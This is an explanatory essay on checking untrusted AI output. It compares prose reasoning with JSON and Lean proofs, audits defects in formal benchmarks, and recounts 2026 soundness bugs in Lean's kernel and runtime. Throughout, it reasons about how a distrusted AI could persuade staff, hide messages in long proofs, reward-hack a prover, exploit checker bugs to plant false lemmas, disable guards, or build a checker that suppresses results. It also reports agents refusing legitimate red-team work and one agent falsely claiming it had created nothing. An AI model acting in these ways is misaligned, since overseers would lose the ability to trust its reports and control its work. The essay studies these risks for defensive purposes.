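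Nguyen, Silva and colleagues (2026), in *Constrained Decoding*, show mathematically why blocking invalid tokens need not reduce accuracy. Suppose a model has finished its reasoning and would write the right answer with probability P. Blocking changes this to

P′ = P / Z,

where Z is the share of probability that the permitted tokens had at each step of the right answer, multiplied together. Z can't exceed 1, so the right answer never becomes less likely, provided that the format permits it. For example, if a model gives the right answer 60% of the time, a wrong but well-formed one 20% of the time and a malformed one 20% of the time, blocking the malformed answers raises its accuracy to 60/80, or 75%. The theorem holds the reasoning fixed, so it doesn't apply when the format changes how the model reasons.

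### Reasoning inside the format or before it

A model can write its reasoning in one of the JSON fields, or it can reason freely out of sight and convert only the final answer. Fan (2026), in *Capacity, Not Format*, compared these designs on 100 hard competition problems:

| Model | Free prose | Reasoning inside JSON | Free reasoning, then JSON |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 91% | 92% | 94% |
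| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 89% | 54% | 82% |
| GPT-4o | 53% | 42% | 58% |
| GPT-4o mini | 60% | 37% | 57% |

Three of the four models scored 11 to 35 points lower when they reasoned inside the required format, and reasoning before the formatted answer recovered most or all of that loss. The fourth, Sonnet, scored no lower with either design. Even a strong model may do slightly worse on problems near the limit of its ability. On a harder set, reasoning inside JSON lowered Claude Opus 4.7's score from 96.2% to 91.0%, a difference of seven problems out of 133.

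The result for Haiku 4.5 seems to contradict *The Format Tax*, where the same model lost no accuracy on competition mathematics. This is probably because Lee and colleagues asked only for reasoning and an answer, while Fan also asked for known values, an approach and a verification of each step. Haiku often ran out of tokens before it finished. GPT-4o mini also did worse as the form became more demanding, scoring 60% in prose, 51% in simple JSON and 34% in Fan's elaborate version. When it had to submit its answer directly to another program, it usually skipped the reasoning and scored 10%. A laboratory that designs its own forms should keep them short.

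Users can't detect these losses by checking an answer's format. *The Constraint Tax* (2026) warns that small models can return a wrong answer in a valid format.

Letting a model reason before it puts its answer in a fixed form takes fairly little extra computation. When Lee and colleagues had the open models answer in prose and then convert the answer in a second call, accuracy rose significantly in 42 of 72 comparisons and fell significantly in two, while the number of tokens roughly doubled. In a method from *Thinking Before Constraining* (2026), the model reasons freely until it produces a signal, and software then enforces the format for the answer alone. This added fewer than 15 tokens in the *Constrained Decoding* experiments.

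When an AI reasons in prose before giving its answer in a fixed form, a laboratory that distrusts it must decide what to do with the prose. Deleting it unread protects the staff from persuasion but destroys evidence of how the AI chose its answer. If the staff read it whenever an answer looks odd, the AI can give odd answers to get a chance to persuade them. A second model that converts the answer into the required form has to read the prose and could be persuaded too, since the automated judges in earlier experiments were fairly easy to sway. It is safer to have the untrusted model fill in the form itself and to release only the form.

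### Prose proofs and formal proofs of competition problems

Lean is much more demanding than JSON, and in 2025 models were far less successful at writing proofs in Lean than in prose. *The Open Proof Corpus* (2025) compared the two using PutnamBench, a collection of problems from an American university competition. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote correct prose proofs for almost 83% of a subset of the problems. Goedel-Prover-V2, the best model in the comparison at writing formal proofs, proved less than 19% of PutnamBench in Lean.

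At these rates, a laboratory with 100 such problems would get 83 correct proofs and 17 wrong ones from the prose model, with nothing to mark which are which. The formal prover would produce about 19 proofs, all of them checked. A laboratory that accepts only formal proofs would therefore give up about 64 correct solutions.

In return, nobody has to find the 17 wrong proofs. Suppose readers would catch 80% of them and mistakenly reject 10% of the correct proofs. The laboratory would keep about 75 correct proofs, far more than 19, along with three wrong ones. But if it based a new result on ten of these proofs, the chance that all ten were correct would be only about 64%. A dishonest AI could make this worse by putting its mistakes in the most important results.

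This loss has shrunk quickly. A private system called Seed-Prover proved 50% of PutnamBench in Lean, although *The Open Proof Corpus* warns that it is an agentic system and the prose models had no such help. *Hilbert* (Varambally, Voice and colleagues, 2025) combines a general model that reasons in prose with a specialised Lean prover. When the prover fails, the system splits the problem into smaller ones and tries again. *Magenta* (Leang, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports Hilbert's score on PutnamBench as 70%. At that rate, our laboratory would lose 13 solutions instead of 64.

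Results from the International Mathematical Olympiad show a similar gap. According to *An Open Recipe for IMO Gold* (2026), Google DeepMind's AlphaProof and AlphaGeometry 2 used formal methods in 2024 and together came within one point of a gold medal. In 2025, systems from Google and OpenAI reached gold with prose proofs.

*Ramanujan Challenge Results* (2026) describes a challenge that accepted prose, computer algebra and Lean. The first correct solutions to three of its questions were prose proofs with no Lean version, so a laboratory that insisted on Lean would have waited longer for those answers. Prose-only entries also had the highest share of correct prose proofs, but they came from just four entrants.

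### Harder mathematics

The gap is wider in some fields than in others. *MA-ProofBench* (Pu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested models on mathematical analysis, which deals with limits and continuity. Experts wrote the formal statements, so the models only had to prove them. GPT-5.5 did best, proving 16 of 100 undergraduate theorems and 5 of 100 from doctoral exams when given eight attempts at each. Models did substantially better on the same problems in ordinary language.

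One common failure was citing theorems that don't exist in Mathlib, Lean's main library. A human reader might overlook a misremembered name if the argument is sound, but Lean rejects the file. Pu and colleagues note that older benchmarks concentrate on fields that are easier to formalise, such as algebra and elementary number theory. A laboratory that accepts only Lean will tend to get more help in the fields with the best libraries. This could influence what its researchers work on, even if the AI does not try to steer them.

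Models also struggle with advanced algebra. In *FATE* (2025), the best model proved only 3 of 100 advanced problems with 64 attempts at each, and no model proved any problem in the hardest set. Those models are now about a year old or more, so current ones would probably do better.

Much of the difficulty is in completing a long proof. *ProofGap* (2026) breaks written solutions into single steps and asks models to prove each step in Lean. GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 4.8 each proved 88% of the steps, but only 21% and 14% of the complete exercises. If each step had an independent 88% chance of success, a twelve-step proof would succeed about 21% of the time. The experiment allowed only 8,192 tokens per attempt, which may be too few for a long proof. Even so, these models look much more useful for single lemmas than for whole proofs.

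### Using prose to find formal proofs

Writing prose first also helps models produce Lean. Most of the models in *FATE* worked out an ordinary proof before formalising it, even without being told to. *MathCoPilot* (2026) tested three models writing Lean directly and then writing a prose proof first. With the prose proof, successes rose from 10 of 63 attempts to 20. On one problem about an integral, all three models found the right argument, but their Lean files still had gaps marked `sorry`. A laboratory that accepts only Lean would receive nothing usable from those attempts.

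*Magenta* uses failed Lean proofs to correct solutions written in prose. One model solves the problem, another states the problem and its answer in Lean, and a third writes the proof. When Lean rejects the proof, a judge decides whether the error is in the mathematics or the code. In one example, the first model got π⁷ where the correct answer was π⁶, and the system sent the problem back for another derivation.

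Leang and colleagues report that this method solved all 93 problems in their three contest sets. With a small reasoning model, it also solved all six problems from the 2026 International Mathematical Olympiad. The average gain over the same reasoning models alone ranged from 9 to 26 points, so requiring a formal proof can improve accuracy if the AI can use the checker's feedback. The comparison with rival models is less impressive, because each rival had only one attempt while *Magenta* could try repeatedly. A language model also judges whether the Lean statement matches the original problem, and Lean's kernel can't correct errors in that judgment.

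Models can already be very successful at writing formal proofs of published results. *Paper2Lean* (2026) tested two models on 81 fixed statements from three mathematics papers, and both models proved all of them. Some of the Lean developments were more than 1,000 lines long. The three mathematics papers date from 2003 to 2015, so the experiment tested whether the models could formalise known mathematics. It doesn't show that they could have proved new theorems of similar difficulty.

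### Computing cost and length

The *Paper2Lean* results took a lot of computing. GPT-5.6 Terra used about 400 million tokens in total, or 4.9 million per statement. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash used 16.8 million per statement, and it used 926 million on a single paper with 38 statements.

Almost all the cost of formal proving comes from generating text with the model. *Compile to Compress* (2026) found the cost of running Lean negligible by comparison. The cost also depends heavily on which model is used. In *SorryDB* (2026), which tests models on unfinished theorems from real Lean projects, the estimated bill ranged from $171 for Qwen 3 to $5,614 for Gemini 3 Pro. A well-funded laboratory can afford such sums for important results, but probably not for every minor lemma.

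*A Formalisation of a Special Case of the Union-Closed Conjecture in Isabelle/HOL* (2026) says that a formal proof is typically about four times as long as the original text, and that ten times is not unusual. The paper's own formal proof was slightly shorter than the paper it formalised, partly because earlier work had already formalised the background and Isabelle's automation filled in many steps.

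AI-written proofs tend to be longer than human ones, even when both are written in Lean. *Lean Census* (2026) found median proof lengths of 22 to 49 tokens in AI-generated libraries and 10 to 17 in human-written ones. The libraries contain different theorems, so the AI's style may not account for the whole difference. Extra length gives an untrusted AI more places to hide a message. *Studying proof data with proof theory* (2026) describes a tool, ProofOptimizer, that more than halves the length of AI proofs on competition benchmarks.

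### Training models to write checkable solutions

Developers can train a model to write solutions that a weaker checker can follow, instead of requiring a formal proof. Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024) did this in *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*. A small model, the verifier, learns to predict whether a solution is correct. A "helpful" prover learns to write correct solutions that the verifier accepts, while a "sneaky" prover learns to write incorrect solutions that it accepts.

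As training went on, the helpful prover became more accurate and the verifier became harder to fool. People with limited time got better at judging the helpful prover's solutions but worse at judging the sneaky prover's, so the same training also produced a model that was better at deceiving people. Someone who receives a clearly written solution from an untrusted AI doesn't know which kind of prover wrote it.

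Training for clarity can also reduce accuracy, a loss that researchers call the legibility tax. *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (2026) suggests that this happens partly because one model must learn to be correct and checkable at the same time. It may also happen because the model could not reason before writing its solution. The paper proposes leaving the original solver unchanged and training a second model to translate the solver's solutions into a form that the verifier can follow. In experiments, this made the solutions easier to follow without reducing accuracy, but the paper leaves measuring how much it helps human readers to future work.

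The translator helps for much the same reason as converting to JSON after free reasoning: the solver only has to solve the problem. But the verifier is a trained model, so a capable enough prover may still get a wrong answer past it. If the translator wrote Lean, the Lean kernel could check its work instead, though a formal proof would take much more computation.

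## Tests of proof checkers against untrusted proofs

Persuasion has no effect on a kernel, but a bug can make it accept a false proof. Before the kernel runs, somebody has to write the statement and its definitions, and a large front end has to turn the text of the proof into a proof term. The kernel also depends on a compiler and on the runtime, the low-level code that manages memory and text while a program runs. A fault in any of these layers can cause a file to be accepted even though it proves nothing useful. People found many such faults in 2025 and 2026, often with an AI's help.

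### Wrong statements

In *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking*, Ammanamanchi, Bhat and Biderman (2026) audited five collections of Lean problems that researchers use to compare AI provers. The 13 versions of these collections contain 10,318 problems in total. Automated checks raised 4,833 warnings, for example about a division with no guarantee that the divisor is nonzero. For 398 of these warnings, the software also produced a machine-checkable certificate of a defect, such as a counterexample.

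The 398 certified defects can't be converted into an error rate, because several versions repeat the same problems and more than half of the defects (208) are in one collection, ProverBench. Nearly all of those seem to be axioms that a prover could cite, rather than false statements. FormalMath, the largest collection, is a better guide, with 141 certified defects in 5,560 problems, or about one in 40. At that rate, a laboratory that had 1,000 questions translated into Lean would get about 25 statements with a defect that software can demonstrate, plus an unknown number that pass every automatic check but don't match the question.

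One ProverBench problem was already wrong in English. It states that the integer solutions of x² + y² − 1 = 4xy satisfy x + u√3 = (2 + √3)ⁿ, where u = y − 2x, but x and u should be swapped in the formula. For n = 1, the formula as stated gives x = 2, u = 1 and y = 5, so x² + y² − 1 is 28 while 4xy is 40. After the swap, x = 1, u = 2 and y = 4, and both sides are 16. The Lean translation kept this mistake and also left out the definition of u.

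Other translations are too weak. One covered only the proof of an inequality and omitted the part of the original problem about when the two sides are equal. Another contained contradictory assumptions, from which any conclusion follows.

An AI can benefit from a formal statement that is weaker than intended without intending to deceive. Ammanamanchi and colleagues describe how Aristotle, the prover von Hippel used for his theorems, settled Problem 124 in a database of questions posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. The formal version was weaker than the question Erdős intended, and nobody noticed until the AI found a trivial proof.

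Statements that are too strong waste effort. Ammanamanchi and colleagues gave two provers 20 problems with certified defects, and neither prover solved any. After the team corrected the statements by hand, one prover solved three and the other solved two. Researchers might drop a good idea because the AI kept failing to prove a badly written version of it.

Language models can help find mismatches, but they raise many false alarms. In a test on 92 problems, GPT-5.2 found 91% of the errors, but only 24% of its warnings were correct, so a person would have to sort through about three false alarms for every real error it found. Most of the known errors came from reports and corrections by other users, so the test may have missed kinds of error that nobody had noticed.

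### Definitions and axioms

A statement can look right and still depend on a definition that differs from the usual one. When ProofNet, one of the five collections, first appeared, Lean's library had no definition of a "perfect set", so ProofNet included its own. A later version uses the library's definition. Mathematicians treat the two definitions as interchangeable on paper, but in Lean somebody has to prove that they are equivalent before a theorem about one can be applied to the other.

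By default, Lean also treats some undeclared names as new variables, so a typo in an AI's translation may change the theorem without causing an error message. Ammanamanchi and colleagues recommend turning this feature off, which takes one line of code.

Axioms are easier to check, since Lean can list them. If a file contains an axiom asserting the theorem, any prover can "prove" the theorem by citing it. Mathematicians occasionally have a good reason to add an axiom, such as to stand in for a published result that would take years to formalise. But in a 2025 thread in the Lean Zulip Chat Archive, Jason Rute warned that every axiom makes a proof twice as hard to trust. He also said that AIs had rarely exploited quirks of Lean so far.

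Developers now train provers by reinforcement learning, with a reward for each proof that Lean accepts. This can encourage a model to earn the reward by exploiting faults in the scoring (reward hacking). *LongCat-Flash-Prover* (Meituan LongCat Team, 2026) describes a safeguard against this for a prover with 560 billion parameters. For a proof to count, Lean had to accept it and the submitted file had to pass a second check. A separate program parsed the original statement and the file and compared them strictly, to catch files that altered the theorem or the context in which Lean processed it, or that relied on axioms the model had made up.

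The finished model solved 41.5% of PutnamBench with up to 220 attempts per problem. More attempts help a prover find proofs but also give it more chances to hit a loophole, so the comparison program has to work every time. The team used another model to reject Lean translations that didn't match the original English questions, so that step still depends on a model's judgment, which can be wrong.

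### The front end

In versions of Lean before 4.20.0, one search tactic could report success without producing a theorem that had passed the normal kernel check. Ammanamanchi and colleagues say that this fault affected at least three proofs claimed by DeepSeek-Prover-V2, one on the miniF2F benchmark and two on PutnamBench. The evaluation counted these proofs as verified because Lean's front end reported success, but the kernel had never checked them.

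In an August 2026 audit, Vamshi and Yang (2026, *Reward-Oracle MCTS for Formal Theorem Proving*) checked which axioms each compiled proof depended on. The usual filter searches the text for `sorry`, the placeholder for an unfinished proof. Some proofs by the 7-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-Prover-V2 passed that filter even though they depended on the axiom behind the placeholder.

| Attempts per problem on PutnamBench | Invalid proofs removed from ordinary sampling | Invalid proofs removed from a tree search |
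|---|---|---|
| 32 | 4 | 11 |
| 128 | 8 | 19 |

These numbers are large for such a hard benchmark. With the same search and 32 attempts, the prover Goedel-Prover-V2-8B solved 26 of 659 problems. Vamshi and Yang don't attribute the invalid proofs to the search. They conclude that evaluators should audit what the kernel received, because a scan of the text can miss it.

At least part of the comparison used Lean 4.15.0, which predates the repair to the search tactic. Researchers often keep an old version so that their results are comparable with earlier ones, which also keeps that version's faults in their setup.

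The front end is also hard to secure because Lean lets a file change how Lean reads it, a feature mathematicians use to introduce their own notation. A malicious file could use it to redefine the word `theorem`, according to *Can you hear the shape of a Lean soundness bug* (2026), a LessWrong post by formal methods practitioners Max and Thomas. A Lean file can also run programs, so opening an untrusted AI's file outside a sandbox risks an ordinary computer attack.

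### The kernel

The most serious fault is a soundness bug in the kernel, which lets it accept a proof of a false statement. A prover can then derive any other false statement from that one. Lean's developers fixed two such bugs within a week in July 2026.

Patrick Hulin found the first bug with the help of GPT-5.6 Sol. According to Lean's release notes of 22 July 2026, an attacker could use it only by running a malicious program in the same process as the kernel, and such a program already had more direct ways to get a bad proof accepted. People who used comparator, which checks an untrusted proof against the user's own copy of the statement, were safe.

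The other bug came to light through the Collatz conjecture, which says that every positive whole number eventually reaches 1 if you repeatedly halve it when it is even, or triple it and add one when it is odd. Starting from 6, for example, this gives 3, 10, 5, 16, 8, 4, 2 and 1. Nobody has proved or refuted this famous conjecture. On 25 July, Ramana Kumar published a Lean "disproof" that he had produced with AI assistance. It contained no unfinished steps, and Lean accepted it.

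Machine Logic's *Why is it all in the kernel?*, a blog post about the case, reports that nanoda, an independent checker, accepted the disproof too. According to Lean's release notes of 28 July 2026, Kumar's file exploited both the Lean kernel's incomplete checking of one kind of type definition and an unrelated bug in nanoda. Nanoda's developers had only just repaired that bug after someone else reported it. Comparator didn't help either, because it passes the proof to Lean's kernel.

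The forum user skybrian quotes the developers' timeline of the repair in *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*. Kiran Gopinathan reduced the disproof to a small example on 28 July and reported it, and the developers published a fix one hour later. The kernel now checks the part of the definition that it used to skip.

Lean's developers kept looking for bugs. The release notes of 14 September 2026 list three soundness issues that AI adversarial testing had revealed, probably including the two from July, as well as a series of extra defensive checks. Machine Logic points out that people have also found such bugs in Isabelle and many other proof assistants, and that the next one could turn up anywhere.

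### The compiler and the runtime

Lean has a tactic that proves a claim by compiling a program and running it. This is much faster than doing the calculation in the kernel, but it requires trusting the entire compiler as well as the kernel. Ammanamanchi and colleagues note that known compiler bugs have led to proofs of false statements through this tactic. Evaluators can forbid it, as comparator does, but some proofs will then take longer to check.

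Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) describes a bug in an even lower layer. While testing GPT-5.6 for code review, the security company found a bug in the function Lean uses to extract parts of a text. The bug allowed a nonsensical proof of Fermat's Last Theorem to get the usual blue check marks. The company stresses that the bug was not in the kernel. It affected every stable version up to 4.33.1, and the developers fixed it in the first release candidate for 4.34.0.

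Verified programs depend on the same foundations. Ten AI agents built lean-zip, a version of the compression library zlib, and proved that compressing and then decompressing any data smaller than a gigabyte returns the original. (Two functions that returned their input unchanged would also satisfy that theorem, so the project also needs its proofs about the compression format.) *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug*, a post on the blog To Proof Maintenance & Beyond!, describes an attempt to break lean-zip. The blogger told the AI model Claude to attack the code, after removing the theorems and documentation so that Claude wouldn't learn the code was verified and give up.

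Claude used fuzzers, programs that feed in huge numbers of altered inputs and watch for crashes. Sixteen of them ran for about 19 hours and made almost 106 million attempts. They found no memory faults in the verified code, but they found two faults outside it. One was that the program could crash on a damaged archive because it used the file size given in the header without checking it, and nobody had proved anything about the part that reads headers. The other was in how Lean's runtime reserves memory. It affected every version of Lean 4 at the time, and the proofs had assumed that the runtime was correct.

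The blogger thinks the remarkable result is that a determined search found no security holes in the code the proofs covered, and I agree, because compression libraries have a long history of them. But a user told only that lean-zip was "verified end to end" would have expected it to survive a damaged archive.

### Frozen statements and several kernels

Comparator defends against most of the attacks on the front end. It compares the statements, allows only a conservative list of axioms, and takes only an export file out of the sandbox. This file lists definitions and proof terms and contains no executable code, so it is a stricter version of the restricted output that the users originally asked for.

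Rute had argued for a tool like this in May 2025, in another thread of the Lean Zulip Chat Archive. He wanted a checker that people could reasonably use on AI-generated proofs, and any failure of which would shock people as much as a kernel bug. But comparator can't be more reliable than the kernel it uses. According to Lean's later release notes, some of the bugs remain after the export and affect comparator's users unless they also run an external checker such as nanoda.

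Having more checkers should make attacks harder. Lean's slides of June 2026 list the C++ reference kernel and three others, two written in Rust and one in Lean. A public "arena" runs kernels against one another, and anyone can submit a new kernel. If two kernels disagree about a file, at least one has a bug.

Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* gives the usual argument for this arrangement, that a bug in one version is unlikely to be present in another. This works for accidents. If each of two kernels had an independent 1% chance of accepting some faulty proof, both would accept it only one time in 10,000. But an attacker doesn't choose faulty proofs at random. Kumar's disproof relied on two unrelated bugs, one in each checker. With each extra kernel, the attacker has to do more work to find another bug and exploit it in the same file, but the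 odds don't multiply as they do for accidents.

Developers could also prove that a kernel is correct. Kumar co-authored Candle, a verified checker that his company uses. The disproof was partly publicity for the company's launch. Mario Carneiro and others are working on such a proof for lean4lean, a Lean kernel written in Lean. The type definitions behind the Collatz bug are among the last parts they have to cover. Even a finished proof would only show that the kernel follows the written rules of Lean's logic, so people would still have to get those rules right.

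If the AI wrote the statement and the users froze it without reading it carefully, all of these tools will preserve any mistake in it.

### Checking without trusting the solver

Many tools for verifying software have no small kernel. For example, Verus, which checks Rust programs, turns each requirement into a logical question and passes it to the solver Z3. If Z3 returns "unsatisfiable", meaning that no case violates the requirement, Verus accepts the program. Z3 is large and has had dozens of soundness bugs. An AI rewarded for passing Verus would benefit from finding another.

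Philipp (2026), in *Zero-Trust Formal Methods*, makes the solver show its work. Suppose four requirements apply to two yes-or-no values, x and y:

1. x or y
2. x or not y
3. not x or y
4. not x or not y

If x is false, requirement 1 makes y true and requirement 2 fails, so x must be true. But then requirement 3 makes y true and requirement 4 fails, so no choice of x and y works. A solver can write down these two steps and the numbers of the requirements each step uses. Following this list is much simpler than finding it, so the checker can be small enough to verify.

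In Philipp's system, AI agents (mostly Claude Opus 5.5) write all the code and proofs. A person decides what to build and reviews the specifications, which the system then freezes. For most kinds of certificate, separate agents write two checkers, one in Isabelle and a faster one in Rust. The Rust checkers are verified with Verus, which relies on z3, so the system also requires a certificate for every answer z3 gives during that verification. A manifest lists everything that users must still trust.

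The system certified all 3,726 queries that Verus had sent to z3 for 20 pieces of software, and certifying them took about as long as the original verification. But 3,533 of those queries came from verifying the system's own three checkers, and the other 17 pieces of software were small examples that Philipp or an agent had written earlier. Philipp says that coverage of arbitrary code could be lower. The two checkers for a different kind of solver, which searches for attacks or best plans, accepted 15,662 of 15,693 proofs.

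He also planted defects to see which of them would get through:

| What the planted defect attacked | Planted | Accepted at first | Accepted after repairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| The verified proof checker | 5 | 0 | No repair needed |
| The check on the translation into solver questions | 39 | 0 | No repair needed |
| The protection of frozen specifications | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| The scan for skipped proofs | 4 | 2 | 0 |
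| The rule against tests that test nothing | 7 | 7 | 0 |
| The trusted code that prints the verdict | 3 | 3 | 0 |

The checkers and the translation check stopped all 44 defects aimed at them, but the surrounding process let through 14 of 17. For instance, the system blocked changes to a frozen specification through the editing tools but allowed the same changes through shell commands. The repairs stopped every planted defect, but Philipp warns that this is little evidence that they would stop the next variant. The guards also run under the same computer account as the agents, so an agent that set out to disable them might succeed. Moving the guards out of the agents' reach would fix this, but he leaves that to future work.

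Philipp first tried using autonomous agents as attackers, but their safety training made most of them refuse or stop. One produced an attack before the trial ended. The attack changed the code that prints the verdict, but the agent claimed in its final report that it had created nothing. Philipp concludes that people should inspect the files rather than rely on an agent's report, and the same reasoning supports preferring a proof to prose.

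Specifications caused trouble here as well. The formal description of one of Verus's internal languages failed four of six independent reviews, although the agents' own software reported complete success every time. In the fourth review, the system certified a reviewer's example that was false, because two trusted programs read the same text differently. The reviewers were AIs from the same family as the agents that wrote the code, so they may have shared some of the same blind spots.

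One danger Philipp lists, which has no mechanical fix, is that a checker could meet his specification while secretly rejecting certain valid proofs or copying its input to somebody else. The specification requires only that whatever the checker accepts is correct. He didn't build either kind of checker, but the wording of the theorem allows both. An AI that writes the checking software could therefore gain the power to suppress results, much as an oracle can by declining to answer. Only a person who reads the specification with that danger in mind is likely to prevent this.

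### Fast repairs and quiet errors

Defenders of formal checking can answer that people found these bugs and fixed them quickly, and that a checker is far easier to harden than a human reader. Much of the record supports them. Lean's developers fixed the Collatz bug within an hour of the report. Philipp reported faults in several solvers and proof checkers on 18 November 2026, and by 21 November the maintainers of the solver clasp had fixed both faults in it. A fix protects everybody who installs it, and users can run their old proofs through the new kernel to see whether any relied on the bug. There is no comparable way to undo the effect of a misleading report on a committee that has read it, or to find out which of the committee's past decisions it influenced.

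However, developers can't repair a fault until someone notices it. The text-cutting mistake that Trail of Bits found affected all stable versions of Lean 4, the first of which came out in September 2023. Some faults also remain after people report them. One of the proof checkers in Philipp's tests accepted proofs with missing steps, although somebody had already reported the problem and proposed a fix.

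The Collatz disproof was also unusually easy to suspect. Experts closely check any claim to have settled a famous problem, and Kumar wasn't trying to keep the trick secret for long. In a comment on the wager, Max says that everybody who reviewed the proof, including Claude, could see that it was a cheat. An AI that wanted to mislead researchers would do better to use such a bug to prove a dull lemma that they already believed. If the lemma was false, they might keep using it until somebody happened to recheck it with a repaired kernel.

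Proofs are also becoming too long for people to inspect. The Hindustan Times article reports that Levent Alpöge, who works at Anthropic, announced a proof of the Riemann Hypothesis on 20 November, written in about 17 million lines of Lean. The next day, the non-profit that develops Lean said it had run the code through its checker and had "full confidence" in the proof. No person could have checked a file of that size in a day, or probably at all. If a proof that long relied on a kernel bug, nobody could count on finding the bug by reading the proof.

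Max has bet Thomas $256 that, within a year of their post, an AI-generated Lean proof will pass comparator and survive at least 48 hours of attention from experienced Lean programmers before someone shows that it is flawed. He argues that reinforcement learning regularly produces models that cheat, and that Lean is now an obvious place to train models. He says it isn't clear whether OpenAI deliberately searched for all the soundness bugs it has reported to Lean's developers, or noticed some of them because a model had exploited them during training.

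Thomas also expects more bugs and more cheating, but he doubts that a cheat would stay hidden. Investigators can load the export file into a fresh copy of Lean without running any of the AI's code, and examine it with as many tools as they like. Other checks often catch a trick that gets past the kernel. For example, if someone rewrites the faulty definition from the Collatz disproof as ordinary source code, Lean's front end rejects it before it reaches the kernel. Software can repeat that test on every definition in a file, so nobody has to read millions of lines.

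I find Thomas more convincing about kernel bugs, at least when a result is important enough for experts to investigate. But the bet also covers proofs with a subtly wrong statement, and he admits he has thought less about those. Audits have found far more faults in statements than in kernels, and checking the proof with another kernel won't reveal them, so a wrong statement is probably Max's best chance of winning.

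## The record from mathematics: proofs without explanations

In 2026, AI companies began sending mathematicians more new theorems than anyone could read, many with a proof in Lean. The companies usually include a prose paper too, but specialists can't follow some of these papers, and other mathematicians refuse to read them. As a result, mathematicians often have a theorem they can trust but no explanation of it, much as they would if prose were banned.

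### What mathematicians want besides theorems

In a 1994 essay, the mathematician William Thurston argued that his profession exists to advance human understanding of mathematics, and that proving theorems is only one part of that work. One of his examples was the four-colour theorem, which says that four colours are enough to colour any map so that neighbouring countries differ. Two mathematicians had proved it in 1976 with a huge computer calculation, and many of their colleagues were unhappy. Thurston thought this was because people wanted to understand why four colours are enough, which the calculation didn't explain, and that it had little to do with doubts about the proof.

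Lean users discussed the essay on their forum in the thread *Discussion* (Buzzard, 2025). Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician at Imperial College London, had posted a slide from a talk by another mathematician, Emily Riehl. She proposed that mathematicians accept AI-generated text as a proof only if it presents the argument in ordinary language and a proof assistant has verified it. An AI that could return only Lean files would not meet the first condition.

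Riehl deliberately asks more of AI than of people. She draws on Thurston's point that a lot is lost when mathematicians put an idea into speech and then writing, so human authors usually know more than their papers contain. If a reader finds a gap, someone can often fill it, and a theorem with a faulty proof often turns out to be true anyway. An AI-written paper may have no such unwritten knowledge behind it.

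Terence Tao, a Fields Medallist, gave a different reason in the same thread. People who search for a proof try several strategies, compare them with earlier work and learn from the failures. Some of what they learn gets into the paper, for example through the order of the argument or a change of notation. A machine's proof can pass every test and still lack this "penumbra of additional insight". Joseph Myers, a Lean contributor, gave an example from formal libraries. An AI might write a thousand proofs based on an awkward definition and tidy each one, whereas a human author would complain that the definition made the proofs harder than necessary, and somebody would fix it.

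Timothy Chow, another mathematician on Buzzard's thread, worried that a strict rule would encourage lying, because many people won't admit to AI help if doing so means months of work with a proof assistant. Jason Rute said he had met a mathematician with a PhD who got the key idea for solving his thesis problem from a language model and kept quiet about it for fear of losing respect. A ban on prose would probably have prevented him from getting that idea from the model.

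Tao suggested a compromise in which authors formalise only the most intricate part of an argument and justify the rest in the usual way. A month later, Johannes Schmitt described a project much like this. GPT-5 had found a proof for an open problem about the geometry of curves. Schmitt and several colleagues had checked the whole proof and formalised a significant part of it with an AI's help.

### Standards for claimed solutions

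Kim Morrison, who works on Lean, proposed a simple rule for AI-generated projects in Buzzard's thread. One file contains the statement and uses only definitions from Mathlib. A second file contains the theorem and nothing else, though it may call on any number of other files for the proof. For the claim that n < n + 1 for every natural number, the two files would contain these lines:

```lean
def StatementOfTheorem : Prop := ∀ n : Nat, n < n + 1

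theorem mainTheorem : StatementOfTheorem := fun n => Nat.lt_add_one n
```

A reviewer reads the first line and leaves Lean to check the second, even if the proof behind it is a million lines long. Morrison limited the rule to theorems whose definitions are already in Mathlib. For other theorems, Morrison would want a person to get the definitions into Mathlib before considering the AI's proof.

Rute (2025), in *Standards for Lean proofs of unsolved problems*, proposed that the community write the statements of well-known open problems. These "challenge files" would state each theorem and leave the proof blank, so that everyone who claimed a solution would have to prove the same thing. Elliot Glazer imagined a website with a single box for a proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, which would display either congratulations or the first mistake. Chow pointed out that such files work only for famous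 problems. A referee checking whether a Lean theorem matches some unknown lemma in a new paper has a much harder job, because no agreed statement exists.

### Two counterexamples

In 1946 Paul Erdős asked how many pairs of points can be exactly one unit apart among n points on a flat surface. Three points in an equilateral triangle with unit sides give three pairs, and two such triangles with a shared side give five pairs from four points. Erdős conjectured that the maximum number of pairs grows only slightly faster than n. In May 2026 OpenAI announced that an unreleased model had disproved the conjecture.

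Mathematicians checked the result first. Mentat's *The redemption proof* (2026) reports that it went to nine of them. Thomas Bloom, who maintains the main archive of Erdős's problems, put his name to a paper verifying it. Buzzard immediately asked whether anyone had formalised the argument in Lean, and nobody had. His Xena Project blog post, *Human mathematicians are being outcounterexampled*, describes what followed. Within a week, the company Logical Intelligence had a Lean proof that the counterexample follows from a deep theorem of number theory. But the proof of that theorem takes more than 100 pages, and nobody had formalised it either. On 26 June, Boris Alexeev of OpenAI announced a complete Lean proof, which the model GPT-5.6 Sol had written under his direction in three weeks.

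The formal proof has 1.2 million lines. Mathlib, which took nine years to write, has 2.3 million. Buzzard ran the code in a sandbox and found that it also proved hard theorems about number systems that had seemed hopelessly out of reach for formalisation a year earlier. He calls some of the code decent and some horrible. Mathematicians therefore gained certainty about the counterexample and a formal proof of some important background theory, but hardly anyone will learn the theory from that file. OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* says that the disproof has already inspired further work, though that work could draw on a prose proof that experts had read.

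The second counterexample came closer to what would happen under a ban on prose. In an ordinary group with four elements, combining any element with itself four times gives the identity, the element that changes nothing. Alexander Grothendieck asked about 60 years ago whether the same holds for group schemes, a more geometric kind of group. In July 2026 another mathematician sent Buzzard a 12-page paper in which Sol claimed that it doesn't. Buzzard replied that he wasn't reading informal mathematics by an AI and asked for it in Lean. Four hours later he had a 1,076-line file written by the model Fable.

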